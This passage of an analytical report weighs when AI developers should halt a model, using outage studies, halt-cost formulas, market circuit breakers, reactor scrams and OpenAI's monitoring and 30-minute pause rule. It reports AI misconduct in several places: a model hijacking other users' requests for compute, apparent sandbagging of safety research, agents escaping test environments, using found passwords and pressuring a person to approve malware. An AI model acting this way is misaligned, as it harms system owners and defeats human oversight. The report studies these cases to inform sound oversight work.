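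Both studies measure the loss of one product. Italians could still use the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location.

### Evidence from 2026

ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it in 2023, so few businesses could have built much on it. It had about 100 million weekly users that November and 500 million by April 2025. Programmers have also gone from asking for snippets of code to letting agents write whole changes. A halt would therefore disrupt more work now than it did in 2023, but people also have more models to switch to.

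Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied the 19 days in June 2026 when nobody could use Anthropic's Fable 5. Hua compared 297 developers who had used it with 8,908 who had used only other models, mainly the older Opus 4.8, and measured the share of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) that projects accepted within seven days. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was an increase of 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3, so there may have been no effect. During the suspension, the Fable 5 users opened about five pull requests a day, slightly more than before the model's release. Most had switched to Opus 4.8, which was named in 74.6 percent of their pull requests.

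This finding is reassuring about losing the best model when the second-best is still available, but we can infer little from it about a halt of every Claude model. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, so nobody had had time to depend on it. Pull request acceptance is also a weak measure, because projects had accepted more than 90 percent of these developers' pull requests even before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019, the developers had merged 95 percent themselves, so acceptance mainly shows that they were satisfied with their own work.

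Many users did not go back to Fable 5. It appeared in 82.3 percent of their pull requests in its first three days but only 26.9 percent in the two weeks after its return. Some of the drop may be because the novelty had worn off or because Anthropic's new classifier blocked more harmless requests. The percentages cover only work done with Claude, so they can't show how many customers Anthropic lost to rivals.

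Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied provider-wide disruptions by compiling a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026 and comparing it with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of its usual level. It was 66 percent two days later and seemed to rebound on the third day, though the rebound could be chance. The total over the four days was about 15 percent below normal. Programs that were already running carried out arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences, at the usual rate. These programs must act within milliseconds, so they can't be waiting for a call to a language model, which takes seconds.

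Wu's results show why it matters whether a business uses a model to build its product or to run it. A halt would delay the next version of a trading program that a model helped to write, but it would immediately stop a customer-service product that sends every question to the model.

| Study | What people lost | What they could still use | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonabi and colleagues | ChatGPT in Italy, four weeks | Copilot, rival chatbots, workarounds | Output down 6.4% |
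| Kreitmeir and Raschky | The same, first four working days | The same | No overall drop for experienced developers, more output from beginners |
| Hua | Fable 5, 19 days | Opus 4.8 and other models | No clear change in accepted code |
| Wu | OpenAI or Anthropic services, eight hours | Other providers | New trading programs down by a third that day |
| Oh and colleagues | All language models, four working days | Search engines and other people | Delayed or dropped tasks, not counted |

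The harm from a halt also depends on what people have learned from the model. Wu cites earlier research in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. But students who let ChatGPT do their exercises seem to learn less, so an outage may even help some of them. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used the timing of ChatGPT outages to estimate the effect on learning, and found that submitting ChatGPT's answers improved the grade on the current question but slightly lowered grades on later ones.

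### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Stopping an agent can leave half-finished changes in other people's systems, whereas stopping a chatbot leaves at most an incomplete answer. Suppose an agent is moving 500 customer records to a new database and deleting each old copy as it goes. If the model stops after 300, neither database is complete. The agent may also have locked the old database against other changes and rented a server that is still charging fees. Its notes on which records had errors may exist only in its session, so nobody knows where to resume. A replacement that starts from the beginning may repeat what the first agent did, which is harmless when copying a record but could mean paying an invoice twice.

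A halt could leave a trading agent's positions open. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes a similar problem caused by a configuration change, although no model was halted. From August 13 to 25, the change prevented a group of trading agents from closing positions at their preset losses or profits. Other software closed 30 positions instead, and when the agents' system resumed, it recorded outdated orders at their original prices. Excluding the interrupted trades changes one agent's summed returns from a gain of 9.9 percentage points to a loss of 4.7. Those trades happened to make money for that agent, but they could just as easily have lost money.

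In an *orderly stop*, the operator's software first refuses new tasks. Each agent finishes its current action, such as copying one record, and does not start another. The software then saves a list of what the agent has done and what remains, releases locks and rented machines, cancels temporary passwords, and gives the list to a person. After a deadline of perhaps two minutes, it cuts off any agent still working. An *abrupt stop* cuts off the agent immediately and leaves the cleanup for later.

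The orderly stop causes less disruption if the agent is harmless, but it gives a dangerous agent two more minutes to act. O'Brien and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. At that rate, two minutes would cost nearly $15 million.

Operators can often avoid this trade-off by having the harness clean up. The harness is ordinary software that keeps running when the model stops, so the operator can cut off the model at once and the harness can still release the locks. This works only if the harness kept its own record of the agent's actions and neither the agent nor an attacker has tampered with it. Programmers can also design tasks to survive interruption. A database can treat the whole move as one transaction, which it either completes or undoes. A payment system can number every payment and reject any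 number it has already processed.

### Preparing for a halt

O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their customers to agree on fallbacks before an emergency, especially where an interruption could endanger people. Customers should test the fallback on real work, since many problems are hard to foresee. For example, the fallback model may accept only shorter documents, or instructions written for the main model may work poorly with it.

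People who are meant to take over from a model need practice too. A junior developer in Oh and colleagues' study called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" because he was used to copying code back and forth without understanding it. A developer like him could not do the model's work during a halt, even if the company had assigned him to.

A second provider is a good fallback if the customer has already signed the contract, met the privacy rules and adapted its software. The customer then has to maintain two versions of its product, which is worth it for a hospital but perhaps not for a recipe app.

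Many contracts guarantee that the service will be available for a minimum share of the time, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that this could push a company to restore a dangerous model. They recommend an exception for emergencies, and refund terms settled in advance so that the cost doesn't deter the company from halting the model. A contract can determine who pays for a halt, but it can't ensure that customers have a fallback, because a customer may not maintain one even if the contract requires it.

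The developer can also exempt critical customers from the halt, but those customers then keep using a model that may be faulty. In O'Brien and colleagues' third hypothetical case, software cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users, and about 15 percent of that group's requests still get irrelevant answers. Exemptions work well when the danger comes from other people's misuse, but not when the model's answers are wrong. The developer may not know which problem it has until it finds the cause, so it should warn exempt customers, who can then check the answers or switch to their own fallback.

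### When the fallback fails too

A fallback is useless if the same fault disables it and the main model. An older version on the same servers will keep working after a bad training update but not after a bad chip configuration. A rival's model will probably keep working in both cases, but it may run in the same cloud company's data centre. Among the model providers' disruptions in Wu's registry that had a stated cause, 27 percent were caused by problems at cloud companies. Since 95 percent of the providers' status reports gave no cause, customers can't easily find out whether two providers share a weakness.

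*Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had problems on September 3, 2026. Google reported no trouble with Gemini, although hundreds of users complained about it on an outage-tracking site. Lyon gives no common cause, and the timing may have been a coincidence. Still, a business with accounts at both OpenAI and Anthropic could have had trouble with both.

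A second provider is much less useful as a backup when the same causes can disrupt both services. Wu's registry lists 887 hours of disruptions lasting between one hour and one day at OpenAI over 22 months, and 838 at Anthropic. That is roughly 5 percent of the time for each, though a disruption did not necessarily take down the whole service. If two providers are each down 5 percent of the time and their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for about 22 hours a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from causes that affect both, they will be down together for about 102 hours a year.

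The fallback may also lack capacity, because everybody needs it at once. If a company with 60 percent of the market halts its model and a third of its users move to a rival with 20 percent, the rival's traffic doubles within minutes. Even without a surge of this size, overload caused 19 percent of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry. Large customers can pay to reserve capacity, but small ones will probably have to wait.

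### Does dependence make developers slower to halt?

O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to become less willing to halt their models as more people use them and rely on them for more sensitive work. Customers and shareholders will object more strongly, and regulators may too. The researchers contrast this with Tay and Galactica, which their owners withdrew within days, before much depended on them.

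These two examples fit the argument but don't test it. Both models were new and had obvious, embarrassing faults, so their owners might have withdrawn them just as quickly if they had had more users. A proper test would need an established model with an equally obvious fault. Grok comes close, and xAI disabled it on X about 16 hours after the trouble began in July 2025, but losing a chatbot that replies to social media posts disrupts few businesses. Businesses did lose access to Fable 5, but it isn't a good test either, because it was three days old and Anthropic took it offline under a government order.

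OpenAI's response to the overly flattering version of GPT-4o suggests that users' dependence on a model may affect what a company does about a fault more than how quickly it acts. Although ChatGPT had a huge number of users, OpenAI replaced the faulty version within about four days of its full release, without shutting anything down, because it had a good earlier version to go back to. Anthropic took about a month to act on complaints about Claude in 2025, but mainly because its staff had not recognised the faults. The argument about dependence will matter most when a model shows an alarming symptom, millions of people depend on it, and the company has no safe version to go back to. None of these cases met all three conditions.

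If a model has ten times as many users, a halt interrupts ten times as many people, but a dangerous fault may also harm ten times as many if the model keeps running. Dependence alone therefore doesn't make halting a worse choice for society. However, the developer loses revenue as soon as it halts the model, while most of the harm from a faulty model falls on other people, perhaps much later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reducing this imbalance with regulation, or with a mutual fund like the clubs through which shipowners insure one another. Members would cover part of a company's losses when it had to withdraw a model, under rules that prevented careless companies from taking advantage of careful ones.

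## Halting now or waiting for a diagnosis

A halt starts costing people something within minutes, and staff often have to decide on one before they know whether an anomaly is dangerous. The argument for halting anyway goes like this:

1. The unknown cause may be dangerous.
2. If it is, harm accumulates for as long as the model keeps serving users.
3. A halt stops that harm.
4. The company can undo a halt, but it can't undo the harm.
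5. The company should therefore halt the model until it knows the cause.

In the third invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a security team acts on this reasoning. An automated limit has already cut off all but the essential users, who are still getting irrelevant answers. Staff notice that these answers all concern biological data and suspect a hacker. At 5 a.m., while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, the team's leader shuts the model down without their approval because the risk is high, the problem is large and nobody knows the cause. Tests later show that the model itself was responsible. A user had asked it to develop a universal antiviral drug, and it had been replacing other people's requests with its own to get more computing power.

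The ending makes the team leader look wise, but the same evidence would fit a routing bug that sent a biology firm's requests to the wrong customers, in which case the shutdown would have been a false halt. Almost any anomaly *may* be dangerous, so the argument as it stands would justify halting a model over nearly anything. It needs a way to weigh the danger against the harm the halt would cause.

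### Comparing the harm with the cost

Let *p* be the probability that the cause is dangerous, *h* the harm per hour if it is, and *c* the cost per hour of a halt. If the company keeps serving, the expected harm is *ph* an hour. If it halts, the cost is *c* an hour. A halt is therefore better when

p > c/h

Both *c* and *h* have to include everyone's losses, not only the company's. If *c* is 1 and *h* is 50, the company should halt when *p* exceeds 2 percent.

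If the chance that a halt is needed is exactly 2 percent, 49 out of 50 halts will turn out to be unnecessary. They still aren't bad decisions, because the company breaks even. Fifty one-hour halts cost 50 in total, and the one that was needed prevents harm of 50.

The formula assumes that diagnosis takes equally long whether or not the model is running. But engineers often diagnose a fault by watching it happen in live requests, which a halt stops. If a four-hour diagnosis takes 12 hours without traffic, the loss from halting is 12 and the loss from serving is 200*p*, so the threshold rises to 6 percent.

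### Restrictions and rollbacks

Companies can usually do something between leaving a model alone and halting it. Suppose a restriction removes a share *r* of the harm and costs a share *k* of what a halt would cost. Its total expected cost is *kc* + (1 − *r*)*ph* an hour, which makes it the best of the three choices when

kc/(rh) < p < (1 − k)c/((1 − r)h)

The company should keep serving as usual below this range and halt above it. The range exists only if *k* is less than *r*, meaning that the restriction removes a larger share of the harm than its share of the cost of a full halt. With *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.2, the range runs from 0.44 to 16 percent. The table shows the expected cost per hour, again with *c* = 1 and *h* = 50.

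| Probability that the cause is dangerous | Keep serving | Restrict | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 30% | 15 | 1.7 | 1 |

At 2 percent, serving and halting cost the same, and the restriction costs less than a third of that. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' advice to set a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown.

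Staff who don't know the cause don't know *r* either. If they think a restriction is equally likely to remove 90 percent of the harm or none of it, they should use the average, 0.45. The top of the range then falls from 16 percent to 2.9 percent, and a halt becomes the better choice much sooner.

The same formula works for a rollback. If staff are 70 percent sure that the latest update caused the problem, *r* is about 0.7, and *k* is small because most users barely notice an older version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which compares responses for prediction software when the patterns in its data change, also gives a rollback a smaller penalty than retraining, since a stored version needs no training. It assigns a penalty to alerting staff as well. Without one, a policy could escalate everything and still score well.

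### Rare losses and the value of a test

Some dangerous causes do no damage for weeks and then contribute to a single catastrophe. For these, *h* is the chance of the catastrophe each hour multiplied by the size of the loss. An hourly chance of 1 in 1,000 of losing 50,000 gives an *h* of 50, so the threshold is again 2 percent.

If the possible harm is a rare loss, a day without incident is almost no evidence that the model is safe. Suppose staff put the probability *p* that the problem has a dangerous cause at 5 percent, and nothing happens for 24 hours. Even a dangerous cause would produce a quiet day 97.6 percent of the time, so *p* falls only to 4.9 percent. Waiting is more informative when a dangerous fault would spoil hundreds of answers an hour, because even one hour without bad answers is then reassuring.

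A test can be much more informative. Suppose *p* is 5 percent and the fault will take ten hours to diagnose and repair, but a test can show within an hour whether the cause is dangerous. Halting for all ten hours gives an expected loss of 10. Halting for the hour of the test, then resuming if it finds no danger, gives an expected loss of 1.45. Serving during the test, then halting only if it finds danger, gives an expected loss of 2.95.

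So it is usually best to halt during the test. But a halt may also have a one-off cost *F*, for example because it leaves agents' tasks half finished. A company that halts at once always pays *F*, while one that waits pays it only if the cause is dangerous. Waiting *w* hours for the test is then better if

(1 − p)F > w(ph − c)

Here that means an *F* above about 1.6, roughly the loss from halting for an hour and a half. Serving is also better if the test works only on live traffic, since 2.95 is far less than the loss of 10 from a full halt.

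Waiting for a test makes sense only if the result could change the decision. Suppose a test wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless causes. If it catches 80 percent of dangerous ones, a pass lowers *p* from 5 to 1.2 percent, below the threshold, and the company can keep serving the model. If it catches only half, a pass leaves *p* at 2.8 percent, still above the threshold. The company would halt whatever the result, so it shouldn't wait.

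### Estimating the probability

When a strange new symptom appears, staff need to know only whether *p* is above or below a threshold. Nobody can state *p* precisely at that point, and a figure like 5 percent may be little more than a guess, but if the threshold is 2 percent, estimates of 5 and 40 percent both favour halting over serving as usual. The decision is harder when reasonable people's guesses range from 0.1 to 10 percent, and then a restriction or a quick test is more useful than a longer argument.

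A record of harmless alarms is limited evidence that a new alarm is harmless. If 9.5 percent of a company's alarms were really dangerous, it would still have a 5 percent chance of seeing 30 harmless ones in a row. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 2 percent, it would need 149 harmless alarms in a row, all similar to the new one.

*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors that stop a robot when its task seems to be failing, calculates a break-even rate of false alarms from average losses instead of estimating a probability for each alarm. If the monitor interrupts attempts that would have succeeded less often than that, stopping at every alarm loses less on average than never stopping. Late alarms lower the break-even rate, because the robot has already spent most of the effort that stopping could save. This approach would suit a company's frequent, minor alarms. It's less useful for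 catastrophes, because a company may never have seen an alarm with a dangerous cause, whereas robots can fail hundreds of times in a laboratory.

People also disagree about costs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* keeps costs out of its decision rules, so researchers can run a rule once and then calculate how well it would have done at any cost ratio. A company could do the same with its past alarms, and managers who disagree about *h* could at least see whether their disagreement matters.

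A symptom can also suggest the wrong cause. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, OpenAI received complaints from late August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was secretly performing badly. The model overcomplicated simple tasks, abandoned methods that worked and blamed invented obstacles, and appeared to be sabotaging safety research. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 10 percent of a hidden checklist in safety scenarios and 16 percent in general capabilities scenarios. OpenAI's engineers found no evidence of deliberate sabotage. They suspect that training accidentally rewarded the model for quietly avoiding contentious subjects.

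Researchers who relied on the incomplete results would have been misled either way, so *p* in the formula should be the probability of serious harm, whether or not the model intends it.

### Harm that a halt doesn't stop

The third premise, that a halt stops the harm, is only partly true. O'Brien and colleagues discuss a user who has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen and circulated it widely. Disabling the user's account can't contain that design, although restricting everyone else's access may prevent a second one. The harm *h* should therefore include only what a halt would prevent. If four-fifths of the harm would happen anyway, *h* falls from 50 to 10, and the threshold rises from 2 to 10 percent.

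The longer an agent runs before it is halted, the more damage it can do. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a company filing in which Anthropic disclosed that four models had left their test environments and entered outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, became an administrator, obtained more credentials and changed the system's settings. A halt in the first hour might have prevented most of that, while a halt in the thirtieth would have left the system's owner with much to check.

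The fourth premise, that only the halt is reversible, also has exceptions. An online shop can refund customers whom a faulty model has overcharged, but a patient may not recover if halting an ambulance service's model delays the ambulance. The premise is most convincing when the anomaly threatens lives and nobody urgently needs the model.

Halting can also hinder diagnosis. Switching off a server may erase its memory, and attackers who lose access know they have been noticed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn who they are, what they want and how to keep them from getting back in. Waiting is defensible if the intruder is producing spam, but not if they are close to getting working instructions for a weapon.

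Staff can avoid some of these problems by choosing what to switch off. For example, they can stop sending users' requests to a server but leave the machine running. In the antiviral story, the partial cut-off helped the investigation because the answers that still reached essential users revealed the biological pattern.

### Different people's costs

A developer that considers only its own losses will set the threshold too high. If it bears 0.6 of the halt cost of 1 but only 5 of the 50 in harm, its own threshold is 0.6/5, or 12 percent, while society's is 1/50, or 2 percent. According to NDTV, Anthropic's filing warned investors that pauses in training, too, could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

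The bias can go the other way inside a company. A safety officer has good reason to halt too often if they would be blamed for failing to halt a model when necessary but not for halting it unnecessarily.

Some people will object to adding up losses across different people, because the formula treats a few minutes lost by each of a million users as equivalent to some number of serious injuries. Hospitals and road planners make such comparisons routinely. Still, customers differ from strangers who could be hurt by something the model helped to make, because customers chose to use the model and can plan for its absence. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for halting the model when outsiders could be harmed. The same reasoning applies equally to outsiders whom a halt would hurt, such as patients who never chose their hospital's software.

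### Very large losses

If the possible loss is large enough, a company following the formula would halt a model even when the chance of that loss is tiny. With *c* = 1 and a loss of 10 billion, it should halt whenever the chance of that loss in the next hour exceeds one in 10 billion. Nobody can show that the risk is ever that low, so the company would also have to halt a model that is behaving normally.

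To avoid halting a model over every tiny chance of catastrophe, staff can count only the risk that the anomaly adds, since the company accepted the ordinary risk when it released the model. That decision may have been wrong, but whether to release a model is a separate question. Staff can also ask for a plausible route from the symptom to the catastrophe, which exists if the model gives instructions for culturing a pathogen but not if it garbles recipes. They also have to count the tiny chance that a halt could itself cause a disaster through some unlikely chain of events.

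A company still shouldn't ignore a small chance of catastrophe that is supported by good evidence. O'Brien and colleagues warn that setting too high a bar for acting could be catastrophic.

### False halts and trust

Each false halt may make the next halt harder to carry out. Customers leave, staff stop believing the alarms, and managers may get rid of the rule that caused the halt. If a false halt costs *d* in lost trust, and diagnosis takes *T* hours, the threshold becomes

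(cT + d)/(hT + d)

With *T* = 4 and *d* = 10, the threshold is 6.7 percent instead of 2. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) gives a similar threshold for systems that use spare computing capacity to improve themselves and must give it back when users need it. When an alert warns of a possible surge in requests, the system should act if the surge is likely enough. The required probability falls as the avoidable loss grows and rises with the loss a false alarm would cause.

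AI companies have publicly reported too few halts for anyone to estimate *d*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) and O'Brien and colleagues both cite as models the emergency stops in financial markets and nuclear power, industries that have extensive experience with them.

In the United States, all stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below its previous close before 3:25 p.m. This "circuit breaker" stopped trading only once before 2020, then four times within ten days in March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts seem to have calmed the market "without causing harm". But the exchanges and their industry regulator wrote the report, with advice from trading firms, so they were judging their own rule. On March 16, the index had fallen 7 percent one second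 after the market opened, before most of its stocks had started trading normally. The halts were meant to give traders a pause rather than to prevent losses, and the index closed more than 7 percent down on three of the four days.

A halt rule can also cause the behaviour it is meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes a "magnet effect", in which prices swing more violently as the market approaches the trigger. In their model, investors fear getting stuck with shares during a halt, so they sell early and bring the halt closer. Data on US stock futures fit this prediction. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey), Hui Chen says that he saw no obvious signs of malfunction before the March 2020 halts, and that the market would probably have been fine without them.

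Other researchers disagree. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which doesn't fit a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest and the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. Even with records of every trade, researchers can't agree on whether four halts were necessary. An AI company will often find it just as hard to tell which of its halts were unnecessary, because it never sees what would have happened without them.

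China's experience is a clearer warning. In January 2016 the authorities introduced a circuit breaker with a 5 percent trigger, then quickly abolished it after it stopped trading on two of its first four days. Wang, Kim and colleagues also criticize these halts in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. Vereckey reports Chen's advice to set triggers with a market's normal swings in mind and to look for direct evidence that the market has stopped working, instead of relying on prices alone. The US MWCB Working Group refused to lower its trigger to 5 percent because triggers that were too low had caused the industry trouble before.

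A magnet effect is possible with AI too, if customers can see a halt coming. A business or attacker that expects to lose access at noon might send the whole day's work at 11:30. This is speculation, and the effect is far from settled even in financial markets. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

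### Reactor trips

A nuclear reactor's emergency stop is called a *scram* or *trip*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines it as a sudden shutdown, manual or automatic, usually by rapidly inserting control rods. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 in the United States between January 2011 and November 2026, or about 49 a year.

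Some of these stops are unnecessary. Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, reviewed 383 reactor trips from January 2007 to July 2012 and judged that a better system or process might have prevented 96 of them. Most of the 96 began with a real fault or an operator's mistake, often in the equipment that supplies water, so they weren't exactly false alarms. But 16 came from the protection system itself, mostly during maintenance or testing. In eight of those, a component failed while a test was holding another part of the system in its alarm state, and the two together shut the reactor down. An AI company that tests its halt system on the live service could cause a false halt in the same way.

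A single faulty part can also produce a false signal. TRTR, an organisation for research reactors, lists a December 2023 case in which a failed amplifier at a university reactor in Missouri falsely indicated dangerously high power.

Quinn and colleagues put the downtime at about two days when a plant trips after suddenly losing demand for its electricity. NukeWorker gives an average of 11 days to return to 95 percent power over the last five years, probably because some plants first had to repair whatever had broken. The industry accepts these delays because a missed trip could be far worse and other power stations can usually make up the shortfall, whereas many AI customers have no such backup.

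Quinn and colleagues mainly suggest reducing unnecessary reactor trips by removing their causes, for example by adding backup controls and testing protection systems less often where risk studies allow it. They also suggest cutting a reactor's power quickly instead of stopping it, which is much like restricting a model instead of halting it.

The nuclear regulator treats an emergency shutdown, or scram, as a possible source of danger. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written on behalf of an industry body, explains that the regulator inspects every unplanned scram and counts it among the events that could lead to an accident. An earlier measure of complicated scrams raised concerns that it might affect operators' decisions. An AI company that counts every halt against the person who ordered it could likewise make people hesitate when they ought to halt a model.

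### Three invented cases

**Garbled text.** An hour after an update, 5 percent of a chatbot's answers turn into invented words. Someone who asked for a recipe can see that the answer is useless, so *h* might be only 2. A halt takes away only the good answers, a loss of 0.95, so the threshold is almost 48 percent. Nobody would put *p* that high. The company should roll back the update and keep serving. It should also warn customers whose software uses the answers without anyone reading them, such as a pharmacy that prints labels.

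If the garbling spreads to 90 percent of answers, the loss from a halt is only 0.1 and the threshold falls to 5 percent. Staff should also read some of the bad answers, in case they have something in common, like the biological data in the antiviral story.

If the number of conversations a classifier flags for biological weapons triples within an hour, the cause could be a new jailbreak, questions prompted by a film about a plague, or a change to the classifier. Staff can check for a classifier change in minutes by rerunning the classifier on yesterday's saved conversations and seeing whether it now flags more of them.

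Suppose *p* is 30 percent and *h* is 50, and that blocking biology questions for everyone except approved researchers would prevent 95 percent of the harm and cause 5 percent of the loss that a halt would. The expected loss per hour would be 15 with the service open, 1 with a halt and 0.8 with the block, so the block is slightly better than a halt. Suppose staff then read 20 of the flagged answers and find working instructions for culturing a pathogen. If this raises *p* to 90 percent, the expected loss with the block rises to 2.3 an hour and the company should halt the service. It should also halt if the jailbreak works on other subjects, because the block would then prevent much less of the harm.

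A customer asks an agent to collect public statistics from government websites. The logs show that the agent went beyond this task and used a password it found in a file to enter a database. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports a similar case from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents found developer keys for US education data but gathered only public information.

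Staff should cut off this agent immediately, because stopping a single agent causes almost no disruption. They shouldn't rely on telling it to stop. AP's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a person into approving malware. Anthropic told the model it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack.

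The company also has to decide what to do about thousands of other agents that use the same model. If network access for agents provides a tenth of the service's value, withdrawing it loses 0.1 an hour. With *h* at 50, withdrawing access is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.2 percent, assuming that this stops the harm. People can still use the ordinary chat. The argument for halting first is strong here because the halt removes little of the service's value and the agents may be doing more damage every minute.

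Gruetzemacher recommends different responses depending on whether a loss of control is accidental or adversarial. An accidental one ends when the systems involved are disconnected from each other, so automatic circuit breakers suit it. An adversarial AI works against the people trying to stop it, so stopping it may take a series of increasingly drastic measures. Staff won't know in the first hour which kind they have, but cutting off network access is a sensible first step for both. If the AI has left a dormant copy of itself elsewhere, restoring access too soon would bring the danger back. Before restoring access, staff should find out which outside systems the AI reached and make sure the owners have changed their passwords.

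## Rules that halt by default, and when to resume

Staff rarely have time to weigh probabilities in the first half hour of an emergency, so a company can decide beforehand what happens if they haven't found the cause by a set deadline. Under a *default-halt rule*, the activity stops unless staff show by then that the alarm was false, while under a *default-continue rule* it keeps running unless they show that it is dangerous.

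A rule that halts by default and one that continues by default give the same result when the evidence is clear. The activity continues if the alarm came from a broken monitor and stops if the logs show an agent stealing passwords. The rules differ only on alarms that staff can't resolve in time, which may be most alarms when the anomaly is new.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a default-halt rule for part of its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams with a highest-priority alert when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", the company expects them to pause the activity.

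The 30-minute deadline for stopping an agent starts with the alert, which may come well after the trouble began. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, so an agent could act for an hour before anyone has to stop it.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools (other software the model can call), for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to any use of Astra with tools. Before that summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began in evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, as Diario TI's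 *OpenAI* (2026) notes.

The monitors run checks that use little compute on everything the models produce and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough reviewers. OpenAI says the monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost.

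It is less clear what happens on public traffic. The August announcement does not promise that a customer's agent will stop after 30 minutes if nobody clears the alert. Read literally, "all inference of Astra with tools" would include customers' agents once OpenAI had released the model, but Diario TI reports that the monitoring covers only part of external use, with adjustments. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also discusses external use of Astra separately from the internal system.

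### Forty alerts a month

Suppose a company gets 40 highest-priority alerts a month and 36 of them are false. Staff clear half of the false ones within 30 minutes and never clear a real one by mistake. The default-halt rule then causes 18 false halts and 4 justified ones.

The result of a default-continue rule depends on how often staff can prove danger in the same half hour. If they prove it for two of the four real alerts, the company makes no false halts, but two dangerous activities keep running.

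| Rule | False halts | Justified halts | Dangerous activities running after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once on every alert | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Stop after 30 minutes unless staff clear the alert | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Continue unless staff show danger | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The default-halt and default-continue rules lead to different actions on 20 alerts, two of which are real. The chance of danger for these alerts is 10 percent, well above the 2 percent threshold in the previous section's main example, so halting is the better default for them even though 18 of the 20 extra halts are unnecessary.

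With the same figures, even the half-hour grace period looks too long. If a dangerous activity does 50 units of harm an hour and halting any activity does 1, letting all 40 activities run for 30 minutes causes 100 units of harm, while stopping them all for that time causes 20. Waiting avoids 18 stops, so it is worthwhile only if each stop also does more than about 4.4 units of one-off harm, as much as a halt of nearly four and a half hours. Stopping a large training run could do that much harm if engineers must rebuild it from its last saved state, but stopping a chat session is unlikely to.

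OpenAI's rule pauses "the activity", which may be one training run among many. If the activity were an entire public service, 22 halts a month would mean an outage about every 33 hours, and customers would soon leave. A default-halt rule for public traffic therefore has to halt something smaller, such as one agent, one account or one tool.

OpenAI has used a halt-by-default rule for single sessions inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and alert its user, who checks what happened and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task better than any reviewer, but also wants it finished and may approve too easily.

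The company could also reduce false halts by clearing alerts faster. If staff cleared three-quarters of the false alerts in time instead of half, there would be 9 false halts instead of 18. Better logs would help, but simply telling reviewers to hurry might lead them to clear a real alert.

All these figures are invented, and OpenAI has published no real ones. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed how often it stops jobs through Control Room, its central switch for research, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

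### The breach of September 2026

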